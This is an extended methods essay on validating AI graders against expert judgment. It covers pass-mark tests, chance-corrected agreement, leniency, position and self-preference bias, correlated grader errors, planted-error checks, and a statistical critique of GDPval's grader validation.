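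The choice of allowance can decide the result. When Calderon and colleagues varied it for four models, nearly all the models failed on every dataset with an allowance below 0.05, and nearly all passed on every dataset with one above 0.3. They recommend 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for trained non-experts and 0.1 for crowd workers, reasoning that replacing an expert saves more money and that experts' grades are more reliable. They also say the choice should depend on the consequences of mistakes.

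But people hire expensive experts mainly for work where mistakes do serious harm, such as checking medical advice, so the default often gives an AI grader the most room for error where errors are likely to do the most harm. A team that uses the paper's recommended 0.2 for experts accepts that, in every 100 items, those on which the AI grader does worse than a typical expert may outnumber those on which it does better by almost 20.

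When most items get the same grade, an allowance of 0.2 can let through a grader that gives every item that grade. Suppose three experts agree that 10 of 100 answers fail, and a program passes all 100 without reading them. Each expert beats the program on the 10 failures and ties with it on the other 90. The expert therefore does at least as well as the program on 100% of the answers, and the program does at least as well as the expert on 90%. With an allowance of 0.2, the program's share only has to exceed 80%, so it wins against all three experts despite missing every failure.

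Calderon and colleagues note that a grader that always answered 5 would pass on factual consistency in SummEval, where 89% of the experts' majority scores were 5 out of 5. Mistral 7B, a small model, did pass on consistency, although its scores over the whole dataset had a correlation of only 0.12 with the experts'. They propose weighting each item by the inverse of its majority grade's frequency. In the example of 100 answers, the 10 failures would then count as much as the 90 passes, the program's share would fall to 50%, and it would fail the test. Teams with lopsided grades should use the weighted version or set a separate requirement for failures.

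### When different experts grade different items

The alternative annotator test needs the same experts to grade many of the same items, which isn't always possible in a large project. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026), which shares all three of the original test's authors, removes that requirement. It draws three human grades for each item, replaces one with the AI grader's, and compares Krippendorff's alpha with and without the replacement. It repeats this on many random resamples of the items. The AI grader passes if, in at least 95% of the repeats, the replacement raises disagreement (1 minus alpha) by less than a tenth.

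If the experts' alpha is 0.60, their disagreement is 0.40. The mixed panel may have a disagreement of up to 0.44, which means an alpha as low as 0.56. One of the three pairs in that panel is still two humans, so the AI grader's own alpha with a person can be as low as about 0.54. The margin is fairly strict when experts agree and loose when they don't. When human alpha was below 0.05, a simulated grader that answered at random passed in 62% to 92% of runs. Omar and colleagues therefore recommend using the test only when human alpha is at least 0.2.

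In simulations where the researchers knew the right grades, the test with 100 items accepted 88% of the AI graders that were more accurate than the humans and about 1% of those that were less accurate. With 200 items, it accepted 98% of the more accurate graders, but only 82% when there were two possible grades. Pass-or-fail rubrics therefore need more than the usually recommended 100 or so items.

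Omar and colleagues then tried 18 models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6, on 20 datasets. With a standard prompt, the models passed in 71 of 201 combinations (35%). Counting each model's best prompt on each dataset raised this to 95 (47%), but some of that gain may be luck, because each model had up to five attempts on the same items. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) advises tuning a grader on separate items, partly for this reason. On four of the datasets, no model passed with any prompt. In one of these, which measured the intensity of loneliness, the human graders had an alpha of 0.90, and replacing one of them with a model lowered it to 0.69 at best.

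For one image dataset, the researchers also had correct labels. Of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as an average person, eight passed, and none of the 36 less accurate ones did. This is good evidence that the test works, though naming the object in a picture is much more clear-cut than judging an essay.

The two tests agreed in 68 of the 94 cases where both could be run. On a dataset about irony, nine models passed the new test and none passed the original. On a dataset about the safety of conversations, four passed the new test and nine passed the original. Both tests are reasonable attempts to measure the same thing, so a team should be cautious about a grader that only just passes one of them.

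### Whether an AI grader's kappa is typical of a person's

*Judge's Verdict*, by researchers at NVIDIA, uses a different criterion. Three experts scored 1,994 answers to questions as wrong, partly right or right by comparing them with a reference answer, and 54 models did the same. A model first had to reach a correlation of 0.80 with the experts' average score, and 36 did. The researchers then calculated its average kappa with the individual experts and expressed the result as a z-score:

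z = (model's kappa − average kappa between experts) / standard deviation of the kappas between experts

A model counted as "human-like" if its z was between −1 and 1, and "super-consistent" if its z was above 1. The top tier had 27 models, of which 23 were human-like and 4 were super-consistent.

The first step is easier to pass than it looks. Agreement between two experts was about 0.80, measured by kappa. If their correlation was similar, a typical fourth expert would correlate at about 0.86 with the average of three, by the formula for matched comparisons. Only ten of the 54 models reached 0.86.

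The second step has a more serious weakness. Three experts form only three pairs, so the standard deviation is calculated from three numbers. It also measures how much agreement varies between pairs, which has little to do with how good a grader needs to be. Suppose the three kappas between experts are 0.79, 0.80 and 0.81. A model then needs a kappa of about 0.79 to count as human-like. If a careless expert replaces one of the three and the kappas become 0.80, 0.60 and 0.60, the pass mark falls both because the average drops to 0.67 and because the standard deviation rises to 0.09. A model with a kappa of 0.58 then counts as human-like.

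The published z-scores also don't fit the stated baseline. The average kappa between experts was 0.801, but a model with a kappa of 0.780 has a z-score of almost exactly zero, and models classed as human-like have kappas as low as 0.753. GPT-4.5, with a kappa of 0.806, is classed as human-like, while a model with 0.804 is classed as super-consistent. The paper explains that the human average changes with the model in the group, but its formula computes that average only from pairs of humans, so it shouldn't change.

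The 27 models may still be good graders. Most of their kappas are within 0.04 of the experts' average, which is close enough for many purposes. But "typical of a human" only describes where a model falls among a few people, and a team still has to decide whether that is good enough for its purpose.

### Older pass marks

Many papers avoid setting a pass mark by using a verbal label. In 1977, the statisticians Richard Landis and Gary Koch proposed names for ranges of kappa: slight up to 0.20, fair up to 0.40, moderate up to 0.60, substantial up to 0.80, and almost perfect above that. They themselves called the divisions arbitrary, but researchers still cite a label such as "substantial" as if it were a finding.

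The label is a poor guide to whether a grader is useful. The earlier example grader that caught 2 of 10 bad answers had a "fair" kappa, which dropped to "slight" when bad answers became rarer, although the grader behaved the same way. If the scale were applied to Gwet's AC1 instead, the same grader would be "almost perfect". The stricter grader, which caught 8 of the 10, had only a "moderate" kappa.

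Essay scoring has more demanding rules. David Williamson, Xiaoming Xi and Jay Breyer of the Educational Testing Service, which runs large exams such as the GRE, set them out in *A Framework for Evaluation and Use of Automated Scoring* (2012):

- The program's weighted kappa and its correlation with human scores should be at least 0.70.
- Neither should be more than 0.10 below the figure for two human graders.
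- The program's average score should be within 0.15 standard deviations of the human average, and within 0.10 for subgroups of test-takers, such as speakers of a particular first language.

The limit on the fall from human agreement is in effect a non-inferiority margin, published years before anyone used language models as graders. It fairly compares the program's agreement with one person to two people's agreement with each other. The limit on the average score catches a problem that correlations can't detect. In Ozturk Birim and colleagues' study of business advice, the AI grader gave scores that averaged just over a point lower than the managers'. A standard deviation on a scale from 1 to 5 can't exceed 2, so the gap was at least half a standard deviation, more than three times the limit.

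The rules are less suitable for a small validation. A testing company can compare scores on thousands of essays, so a measured fall of 0.08 is probably close to the true one. With 100 essays, the true fall could easily be twice that. A team borrowing the 0.10 limit should therefore apply it to the upper end of the confidence interval for the fall, not to the estimate. The limit of 0.15 standard deviations on the difference in average scores is sensible for an exam, but too loose for detecting a difference of 0.1 standard deviations between two chatbots.

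### Setting the mark by the decision

A pass mark should follow from how the team will use the grades. Suppose a medical chatbot gives 10,000 replies a month, of which about 100 are dangerous, and the team uses an AI grader to stop them. If the team can accept no more than five getting through, the grader has to catch at least 95%. To show that with 95% confidence, the grader must catch 59 out of 59 dangerous replies in the validation, or at least 92 out of 93. This pass mark doesn't depend on the grader's overall agreement with experts or on how well the experts themselves perform. If experts catch only 80% of dangerous replies, a grader that matches them isn't good enough.

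The team also needs a limit on false alarms. If the grader wrongly stops 5% of the safe replies, somebody has to read 495 replies a month or those users go without an answer. Whether this is acceptable depends on the team's staff and its users, and no general threshold for kappa can reflect that.

Comparing two models calls for a different mark. Suppose model A gives 5 percentage points more good answers than model B, and the AI grader correctly passes 90% of good answers and correctly fails 90% of bad ones, whichever model wrote them. The difference in pass rates will be

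5 × (0.90 + 0.90 − 1) = 4 points

The grader shrinks the gap by a fifth, and the team can offset this by grading roughly 50% more items, which costs little when an AI does the grading. With the grader that caught only 2 of 10 bad answers, the same gap would shrink to 0.9 points, and the team would need around 30 times as many items as with perfect grades. The calculation also assumes that the grader treats both models alike, which the team has to check separately.

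The pass mark can be much lower if experts will keep grading a random sample of the items and the team uses their grades to correct the AI's. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* suggests that a grader is worth using this way unless its squared correlation with the experts is below 0.2 (a correlation of about 0.45). That standard would be too low for deciding whether to fail a student, but it is reasonable here because the AI grader only has to make the experts' estimate more precise, and the experts' grades remove its average error.

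The right pass mark also depends on what the team will do if the AI grader fails. In their test, Calderon and colleagues assume that the alternative is to hire another person, which makes a person the right comparison. But few organizations would have doctors read 10,000 replies a month. If the alternative is for a doctor to read a random 2% of them, that doctor will see about two of the 100 dangerous replies. An AI grader that catches 70% of the dangerous replies would be a large improvement, even if it failed every test against experts. The team should use it and keep the doctor, while being open about the 30 dangerous replies a month that the grader will probably miss.

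## Finding errors that an average agreement figure hides

An AI grader can meet a sensible pass mark and still make one kind of mistake nearly every time that mistake is possible. Suppose a grader agrees with experts on 180 of 200 answers, or 90%. The 20 disagreements might be borderline cases scattered across the sample, or they might be half of the 40 answers about drug doses. The agreement figure is the same in both cases, so the team has to sort the disagreements into groups and read them to find out which it is.

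| Sort the disagreements by | Possible finding |
|---|---|
| Direction | The AI grader passes many answers that experts fail, but rarely the reverse |
| Type of error | It catches false statements but overlooks missing warnings |
| Severity | Its few misses include most of the dangerous answers |
| Subject | It does well on general medicine and badly on pediatrics |
| Author of the answer | It is more generous to one model than to another |
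| Expert | It matches the most lenient expert and nobody else |

A small group of answers can show low agreement by chance. If the 200 answers are split equally among ten subjects, and the grader's true agreement is 90% in every subject, there is still about a 76% chance that at least one subject will show agreement of 80% or lower. Low agreement in one group is therefore a reason to collect more answers of that kind, with new expert grades, before drawing a conclusion.

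### Leniency in a medical study

In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information*, Afrasyab (2026) took 50 HealthBench conversations and deleted the second half of the user's last message in each. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5, Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.5 Flash each replied to all 50. A reply passed if it acknowledged that information was missing, hedged suitably or asked a question, and failed if it gave confident advice anyway. The same four models then graded all 200 replies. Two independent clinicians graded 50 of the replies without seeing which model wrote them or how the AI graders had judged them.

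| Grader | Replies passed | Compared with the stricter clinician | Compared with the other clinician |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter clinician | 52% | | −18 points |
| Other clinician | 70% | +18 points | |
| GPT-5.5 | 84% | +32 points | +14 points |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 80% | +28 points | +10 points |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 72% | +20 points | +2 points |
| Grok 4.3 | 66% | +14 points | −4 points |

An average agreement figure would have hidden most of these errors. GPT-5.5 agreed with the stricter clinician on 64% of the replies and with the other on 78%, an average of 71%. The clinicians agreed with each other on 74%, so by this measure GPT-5.5 looks almost like a third clinician. But in 17 of its 18 disagreements with the stricter clinician, GPT-5.5 passed a reply that the clinician failed.

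Similar pass rates can hide disagreement too. Gemini passed 72% of the 50 replies and the more lenient clinician passed 70%, but they disagreed on 15. Gemini passed eight of those 15 and the clinician passed the other seven, so the disagreements nearly cancelled out.

The table also supports only limited conclusions about AI graders in general. All four were significantly more lenient than the stricter clinician, but the other clinician was too, by 18 points. Only GPT-5.5 was significantly more lenient than both. Two clinicians and 50 replies are too few to establish whose standard was right. A team that wants to protect patients might reasonably choose the stricter clinician's standard, and would then find all four graders too lenient.

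Sorting the items by type showed that the leniency was concentrated where a clinical question really did lack information. On those 28 items, the AI graders' average pass rate was 29 points above the majority verdict of the three human raters (the two clinicians and Afrasyab). It was only 3 points above on the eight items where users had just asked for help with writing or administration. In some other items, the deletion hadn't removed anything important. The overall gap of 21 points therefore probably understates the problem on the items the test was meant for, though the groups are small and Afrasyab did the sorting as well as some of the rating.

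### Essay marks squeezed towards the middle

An AI grader that is lenient on average may give some marks that are too high and others that are too low. In *Can GenAI be trained to mimic human markers of extended written assignments*, Kay, Rutherford and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 Instant mark 50 first-year bioscience essays from a UK university on seven criteria, with four ways of prompting, and compared the results with the original human marks. Times Higher Education covered the study in *AI tends to mark students' essays higher than humans* (2026).

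The human average was 66 out of 100. The AI averages ranged from about 4 marks lower to 7 marks higher, depending largely on the set-up. When the models had only the rubric and marked each essay separately, GPT-5.1 was harsher than the human markers and GPT-4o's average was about the same as theirs. When the models marked the essays one after another in the same chat, both averaged about 7 marks above the human average. A grader validated in one set-up may therefore be more or less lenient when used in another.

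The AI's errors on weak and strong essays were larger than the error in its average mark. According to the study's statistical model, the AI would give about 66 to an essay a person had marked at 50, and about 67 to one a person had marked at 80.

Some of this compression would appear with any second marker, because each essay had only one human mark, and a very low mark is more likely than an average one to be unduly harsh. Suppose two people's marks have the same average and spread and correlate at 0.6. The second person would then give an average of about 56 to essays the first had marked at 50, and about 74 to those marked at 80. The AI marks rise much less than that between the two groups, so noise in the human marks probably explains only part of the pattern. As with disputed items, a team can avoid the problem by using one expert's marks to sort the essays and another's to measure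 the AI grader's error.

Adding up the marks for each criterion hid further errors. In one set-up, GPT-4o's marks for content averaged 16 points above the human marks, and in another its marks for presentation averaged 8 points below. The largest gap on a whole essay was 24 marks, but the gap on organization alone reached 40. Times Higher Education wrongly reports the 40 as a gap in an essay's overall mark.

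Models newer than GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 Instant have the same tendency. OpRaise's *AI in University Assessment* tested Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 on over 750 essays (University of Cambridge, 2026) from psychology exams and coursework at three UK universities. All three models marked the best essays too low and the worst too high, and prompts designed to prevent this did not eliminate it. The spread of their marks was 47% to 82% of the spread of the human marks. If a university used these models, its class averages would look plausible, but some of its best students would lose their first-class marks.

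### Consistent graders that favor a position

A grader that gives the same verdict every time may be repeating the same mistake. In their test of 21 AI graders, Norman and colleagues showed each pair of answers in both orders. Since every answer appeared first once and second once, each position should have won half the time. They defined position bias as the distance from that half:

position bias = | share of wins for the first position − 0.5 |

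Qwen 3 8B, a small open model, had a position bias of 0.192 on MT-Bench, so one position won 69% of the time. Leaving ties aside, on at least 38% of the pairs it chose a different answer when the order was swapped, because it chose the same position both times. Yet its test-retest reliability, the agreement between repeated runs, was 0.992, the highest in the study. Gemini 2.5 Flash was similar, with a reliability of 0.988 and a position bias of 0.125.

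The high reliability is expected, because the researchers ran every grader at the setting that makes a model's output vary least. A team that cites such a figure as evidence of quality is mostly reporting the effect of that setting. Raw agreement with people didn't expose the problem either, since Qwen 3 8B reached 81% on MT-Bench, only four points below the best grader.

Most of the other graders had much less position bias. Gemini 2.5 Pro had 0.002 and Claude Opus 4.6 had 0.004, although GPT-5.4 had 0.083. The two Gemini 2.5 models differed enough that a team can't assume a cheaper version will behave like the larger one.

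The order of the answers tends to matter more on hard pairs. When Norman and colleagues swapped the answers, the typical grader changed its verdict on 9% of MT-Bench pairs and 17% of pairs on the harder JudgeBench. Llama 3.3 70B's rate rose from 8% to 25%, while Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro changed their verdicts less often on JudgeBench. This flip rate is worth reporting alongside the position bias, because flips towards the first and second positions cancel out in the bias figure. The usual remedy is to grade every pair in both orders and count a win only if the same answer wins both times.

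### Length

Early studies often found that AI graders preferred longer answers. Norman and colleagues found almost no sign of this. For all 21 graders, the correlation between the difference in the answers' length and the verdict was below 0.011. They suggest that the problem has shrunk over the last two generations of models, but warn that they used only one prompt for comparing pairs.

OpRaise found the opposite with recent models. The models gave higher marks to essays that were longer or had a wider vocabulary, more complex sentences or more connecting words. The effects were mostly small, but the same features had almost no relationship with the human marks. Marking an essay by itself may leave more room for surface features to sway the grade than choosing between two chatbot replies does.

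The human comparison in OpRaise matters because the right correlation between length and grade isn't always zero. If the longer answers in a set of items are better, a good grader will give them higher grades, and a grader whose grades don't correlate with length may be penalizing it. A team should therefore calculate the same correlation for its experts too.

### Self-preference

A model may favor its own answers for several reasons. A language model assigns a high probability to text that resembles its own writing. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites work linking self-preference to this familiarity, measured as perplexity (low perplexity means that the text is predictable to the model). A grader could therefore reward its own style without recognizing who wrote the answer, and could also favor answers from related models. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) found that the style of the answers and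 the data used in the later stages of the grader's training both affected the bias. A grader may also miss errors that it would make itself. If a model wrongly treats a drug as safe in pregnancy, it will probably make that error in its answer and then pass the answer when grading.

Comparing graders on the same replies helps separate a model's bias toward its own answers from a real difference in quality. In Afrasyab's study, GPT-5.5 passed 86% of its own replies, while the other three graders passed 70% of them on average, a gap of 16 points. Part of that gap is GPT-5.5's general leniency, since it also passed 83% of the other models' replies while the other graders passed 78%, a gap of 5 points. General leniency doesn't explain the remaining 11 points, and neither does the quality of the replies, because all the graders read the same ones.

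Those 11 points could change a model's rank. When GPT-5.5 was the only grader, its own replies ranked second of four for safety. With all four graders they ranked third, and they stayed third when Afrasyab dropped any one grader. But the evidence for favoritism is thin. The effect for GPT-5.5 alone was not statistically significant. Over all four models the p-value was 0.04, the lowest the test could produce with four graders. Because the study included only one model per company, it also can't distinguish a preference for a company's own models from a preference for a familiar style.

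The UK AI Security Institute has developed a general version of this subtraction. Dubois, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *Skewed Score*, fit all the human and AI grades with one regression. In simplified form,

grade = baseline + grader + author + (grader × author) + item + (grader × item) + length

The "grader" term measures how generous each grader is, and the "author" term measures how good each model's answers are. "Grader × author" measures whether a grader is more generous to one model than those two terms predict, so it would show self-preference. "Grader × item" does the same for particular questions. The terms add up to a score on a hidden continuous scale, which estimated cutoffs convert into grades such as 1 to 10. The method is Bayesian, so it gives a range of plausible values for each term.

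The regression can also explain a poor agreement figure. In one simulated example, Krippendorff's alpha was below zero, which suggests that the graders hardly agreed. When the researchers adjusted for each grader's average generosity, alpha rose substantially. The graders had mostly agreed about which answers were better but differed in how high they marked. A team can easily correct a constant difference like that, but inconsistent judgment may require a new grader.

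All of the paper's examples use simulated data, so they illustrate the method but don't show how large these biases are in practice. The regression can also detect only the biases that the team includes as terms. *Quantifying Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* presents a similar framework and adds ways to correct the biases.

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, used a different control. They took questions that a model had answered wrongly and asked it to choose between its own wrong answer and a better one. Then they replaced its answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question and asked it to choose again. If the model picks its own wrong answer 40% of the time and the other model's 35% of the time, only the 5-point difference is self-preference. The other 35% reflects how hard the questions are for the model.

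The correction removed most of the apparent bias. For Llama 3.1 8B on reading comprehension, an apparent self-preference of 33.5% became −7.6 points. For Gemma 2 9B on general requests, 43.5% fell to 22.9 points, which was still statistically significant. Across reproductions of four earlier studies, the researchers attribute about 90% of the measured self-preference to the grader's uncertainty, and about half the results lost their significance. Most of these models are small or old, but *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) reports a similar result for ten newer graders. GPT-5.5 scored its own answers 0.86 points higher than other models' and Grok 4.3 scored its own 0.67 points lower, but the apparent self-preference disappeared once the study controlled for other differences. Labels naming an answer's author did bias the grades, in both directions, so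 a team should remove them.

Self-preference therefore looks smaller than the early studies suggested, though not always zero. A grader with no self-preference can still be bad, because it may pass every model's mistakes equally often. Even a small bias matters when two models have similar scores. Afrasyab cites work by Pombal and colleagues (2026) in which self-preference moved HealthBench-style scores by several points, even though the rubrics were objective. An easy precaution is never to use a model as the only grader of itself or of a related model.

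### Why several AI graders can share a mistake

A team that distrusts one AI grader may add three more and take their agreement as confirmation. This works if the graders' mistakes are independent. Four graders that each pass a quarter of bad answers at random would all pass a given bad answer only 0.4% of the time.

Afrasyab's results allow a rough test of independence. The stricter clinician failed 24 of the 50 replies. Of those 24, GPT-5.5 passed 17, Claude 16, Gemini 12 and Grok 9. If they had done so independently, the number that all four passed would have been about

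24 × (17/24) × (16/24) × (12/24) × (9/24) = 2.1

All four AI graders passed 31 replies, but the stricter clinician passed only 74% of these, rejecting eight. By the more lenient clinician's standard, all four graders wrongly passed five replies, when just under one would be expected if their mistakes were independent. Some replies are harder to judge than others, which is enough to make mistakes coincide. Whatever the cause, shared mistakes make a unanimous pass less reliable than it would be if the graders erred independently.

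The graders also agreed with each other most on the items where they differed most from the clinicians. They were unanimous on 88% of the items that lacked necessary information, compared with 56% of the writing and administrative items. A team that used unanimity as a sign of confidence would have placed the most trust in the grades that matched the clinicians' least.

Pooling the four graders' votes didn't bring them closer to the clinicians. Under a rule that passed a reply with at least two of the four votes, the panel's kappa with the stricter clinician was 0.30, compared with 0.55 for Grok alone and 0.56 when all four had to pass the reply. Fifty replies are too few to establish which rule is best. Requiring unanimity probably raised agreement with the stricter clinician because it made a lenient panel stricter. It barely raised agreement with the other clinician (0.38, compared with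 0.35 under the two-vote rule).

The essay markers had the same problem. Any two of OpRaise's three models agreed with a weighted kappa above 0.74, while the kappa between their combined mark and the human marks was between 0.33 and 0.61, depending on the university. Noise in the human marks could explain part of that gap even if the models were excellent. But all three models also bunched their marks towards the middle, and combining the marks didn't correct this.

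### Checks that don't depend on expert opinion

Some of these errors are hard to find by comparing more AI grades with expert grades, especially if the experts and the AI grader make the same mistakes. A team can also test the grader on items whose correct grade the team already knows.

The simplest kind is a question with a known answer, as in JudgeBench, where one response in each pair is objectively correct. Strong graders do very well on it. In Norman and colleagues' tests, Claude Opus 4.6 chose the right response in about 96% of pairs (kappa 0.875). GPT-4o did so in 67% (kappa 0.309), not far above the 50% expected from guessing.

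A grader can evidently predict which answer people will like without being able to tell which is correct. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth of 21 graders on MT-Bench, which records what people preferred, but twentieth on JudgeBench, while MiniMax M2.7 rose from seventeenth to fifth. The two were less than two points apart in raw agreement on MT-Bench, where scores are so close that small differences move graders several places. But Llama's result isn't just noise, since it chose the right response on only 66% of JudgeBench pairs.

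These results may understate what current graders can do, because the researchers switched off step-by-step reasoning in the models that have it built in. But choosing between a right and a wrong response is easier than noticing an error in a response shown on its own. JudgeBench also doesn't show how well graders judge qualities like tone, which have no answer key.

Planted errors are closer to ordinary grading. The team takes answers that experts have passed, makes a copy of each with one deliberate error, and has the AI grader judge both versions separately. The grader succeeds on a pair only if it passes the original and fails the copy. Suppose the team makes three copies of each of 60 answers:

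| Planted error | Pairs graded correctly |
|---|---|
| Drug dose ten times too high | 58 of 60 |
| Invented reference | 41 of 60 |
| Important warning removed | 19 of 60 |

The 66% average hides that this grader detects what is wrong in a text much more reliably than what is missing from it. A team can vary the severity of the errors in the same way, with doses that are 10%, 100% and 1,000% too high. It should also include some of the altered copies, unannounced, among the texts the experts grade, because experts miss errors too and the comparison shows whether the AI grader misses different ones.

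Planted errors can be too easy to spot. A false sentence dropped into a good answer may contradict the sentence after it, whereas a model that makes a mistake usually builds the rest of its answer around the mistake. If a language model writes the errors, it may also leave out the kinds that language models fail to detect. The best source is real errors that experts have found in earlier work. Automatic edits need checking too. Afrasyab reviewed the 33 different shortened messages behind the clinicians' 50 items and found that 14 were still answerable, so a confident reply to those wasn't necessarily a mistake.

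The same method works for changes that shouldn't affect the grade:

| Change | Should the grade change? | What a wrong response suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Swap the order of two answers | No, the same answer should win | Position bias |
| Repeat a point in different words | No, or slightly down | Length bias |
| Change the name of the model that wrote the answer | No | Bias from reputation |
| Mark the essays in a different order | No | Earlier essays affect later marks |
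| Reverse the conclusion of a correct argument | Yes | The grader is judging style |
| Remove the evidence for a claim | Yes, if the rubric requires evidence | The grader accepts confident statements |

A team needs to test both edits that should leave the grade unchanged and edits that should lower it. A grader that gives every answer 4 out of 5 passes every test of the first kind, and one that lowers its grade after any edit passes every test of the second. The graders in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, for example, would have looked excellent if the researchers had tested them only on reworded claims.

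## Checking the validation in a published report

Readers of a published report usually can't plant errors in the items or ask for more expert grades. They have only a few percentages and a paragraph or two about the method, but some arithmetic can often show how much the validation supports.

### GDPval's AI grader

GDPval is a good first case because Patwardhan and colleagues disclosed more than most teams do. Its experts compared work by models and human professionals without labels showing which was which. OpenAI also trained an AI grader, built on GPT-5, to make the same comparisons. It agreed with experts 65.7% of the time, while two experts agreed with each other 70.8% of the time.

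The comparison is fair in the most important respect, because both figures compare a grader with one expert at a time. According to the paper's 2026 conference version, Patwardhan and colleagues also did not take part in the grading.

The blinding was weaker than it sounds because the models' writing contained clues to its source. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok sometimes referred to itself by name. If the experts and the AI grader both recognize a machine's work and mark it down for that, they will agree for a reason unrelated to quality.

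The AI grader also reads a rubric for each task, which experts wrote and then refined with a model's help. The paper doesn't say whether the training or the refinement drew on any of the expert grades behind the 65.7%. If it did, agreement on new tasks would probably be lower.

The two agreement figures leave out 12 of the 220 tasks because the AI grader often couldn't handle them, such as when they needed internet access or a programming language other than Python. Leaving them out hardly affects the overall figure, since agreement would only have fallen to about 62% if the grader had been completely wrong on all 12. But three of the 12 were among the only five tasks from software developers, so the validation provides very little evidence about how well the grader judges software work. The figures also omit comparisons on which the grader crashed or gave no valid score, and the paper doesn't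 report how many.

The paper's confidence intervals are probably too narrow, because Patwardhan and colleagues resampled the grades for each piece of work but kept the same tasks. The intervals therefore include the noise in the grading but leave out the uncertainty from the choice of tasks. If agreement varies between tasks with a standard deviation of 25 points, using only 208 tasks adds an uncertainty of about ±3.4 points, which is large compared with a gap of 5 points.

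### A grader that reads nothing

GDPval turns each verdict into a score: 1 if the grader prefers the model's work, 0 if it prefers the human's, and 0.5 for a tie. Agreement on one comparison is

agreement = 1 − |expert's score − AI grader's score|

Opposite verdicts count as 0, and a tie paired with a clear preference counts as 0.5. A grader that called every comparison a tie would therefore score at least 50%.

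A grader that always prefers the human's work gives the model a score of 0 every time, so its average agreement with the experts is 1 minus the average score they gave the model. If that average score is below 0.343, this fixed rule agrees with the experts more than OpenAI's AI grader does. If it is below 0.292, the rule also agrees with the experts more than they agree with one another.

A model's average score is its share of wins plus half its share of ties. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.2* (2025) reports 35.5% clear wins and 38.8% wins or ties for GPT-5, so its average is 0.355 + 0.033 / 2, or about 0.37. For the other models, the combined rate of wins and ties is an upper limit on the average score, and so sets a lower limit on what the empty rule would get.

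TechRadar's *Claude just beat GPT-5, Gemini, and Grok in real-world job tasks* lists several of these combined rates but wrongly describes them as wins alone. The rate for o4-mini comes from the GDPval paper's cost analysis. The paper calls it a win rate, but it probably includes ties too, because the paper's figures for three other models are within about a point of their combined rates.

| Model | Wins or ties | Agreement from always preferring the human's work |
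|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.4% | at least 88% |
| o4-mini | about 29% | at least 71% |
| o3 | 34.1% | at least 66% |
| GPT-5 | 38.8% | 63% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 47.6% | at least 52% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 | between 12.4% and 38.8% | at least 61% |

The paper does not include the last column. Only the column's average can be compared with the AI grader's 65.7%, because the AI grader also agreed with experts more often on the weaker models. Even if Gemini and Grok had both done as well as GPT-5, the empty rule would average at least 66% across the seven models, slightly above the AI grader. If they did worse than o3, it would average at least 67%.

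These averages are approximate because they weight the models equally and because the published rates cover all 220 tasks, while the agreement figures cover 208. The missing tasks could lower the rule's result by up to two points, but the rule clearly does about as well as the AI grader, if not better.

An AI grader can have some skill even if it agrees with experts less often than the empty rule, which never prefers the model's work. Suppose experts prefer the model's work on 30 of 100 tasks. The AI grader also prefers it on 30, and 13 of these are the same. They disagree on 17 + 17 = 34 tasks, so agreement is 66%, while the empty rule gets 70%. But the AI grader found 13 of the model's wins, and picking 30 tasks at random would typically find nine. The empty rule finds none, so it would give every model a score of zero. The AI grader in the report may well have some skill, but a reader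 can't tell this from the 65.7% agreement.

The best empty rule, one that always prefers the same side, also depends on the model being graded. GPT-5.2 Thinking, a later model, had 49.8% clear wins and 70.9% wins or ties, so its average score was about 0.60 with ties counted as half a win. Always preferring the model's work would give 60% agreement, compared with 40% for always preferring the human's.

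### Correcting GDPval for chance

A chance-corrected measure would have revealed this problem. Patwardhan and colleagues write that Cohen's kappa, Fleiss' kappa (a version for several graders) and Krippendorff's alpha are "less directly applicable" because the scores have an order. That is a fair objection to ordinary kappa, but weighted kappa and the ordinal version of alpha account for order. Weighted kappa compares the average penalty for disagreement with the penalty expected by chance. GDPval's formula already gives the first quantity, since 1 minus the agreement is the average penalty when the penalty is the distance between two scores, but it leaves out the second.

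For GPT-5, experts' verdicts were 35.5% wins, 3.3% ties and 61.2% losses. Two verdicts drawn at random from these would differ on average by

2 × (0.355 × 0.612 + 0.5 × 0.033 × 0.967) = 0.466

If the overall agreement figures applied to GPT-5, the corrected figures would be

experts: 1 − 0.292 / 0.466 = 0.37

AI grader: 1 − 0.343 / 0.466 = 0.26

The correction assumes that the AI grader gives wins, ties and losses about as often as the experts do. On the original scale, the AI grader's agreement with the experts is 93% of the experts' agreement with one another, and after the correction it is about 70%. Agreement on GPT-5 was probably below the overall average, which would lower both corrected figures.

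Another result in the paper gives a rough check on the experts' kappa of 0.37. Other experts re-rated the comparisons that GPT-5 had lost, and 23% of their ratings favored GPT-5. If experts' verdicts were unrelated, about 37% would have. The reduction from 37% to 23% corresponds to a kappa of about 0.38. Experts evidently share a standard, but two of them can easily disagree about which piece of work is better.

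### The grader's results on OpenAI's own models

The AI grader agreed with experts less often on work by capable OpenAI models. One reason is that good work is harder to tell apart from a professional's, and experts also agree with each other less about it. But difficulty alone doesn't explain why the grader came closest to the experts' level of agreement on work by other companies' models. Patwardhan and colleagues point to evidence that models favor their own responses, and a grader built on GPT-5 could plausibly have this bias.

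Lower agreement doesn't prove favoritism, though, because a grader that was too harsh on OpenAI's models would also agree with experts less often. To tell whether the grader is too generous or too harsh, a reader needs each model's win rate according to both the grader and the experts. The direction of the error matters to anyone using the grader to compare GPT-5 with Claude.

OpenAI presents the grader as less reliable than its experts. The paper recommends human comparison and says the grader is not "a full substitute", and OpenAI's *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks* (2025) calls it "not yet as reliable as expert graders". OpenAI also used human judges for GPT-5.2's GDPval results. Its cautious statements are better supported than the idea that the grader matches the experts, which a reader might take from the paper's phrase "only 5% below" human agreement.

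### HealthBench's grader

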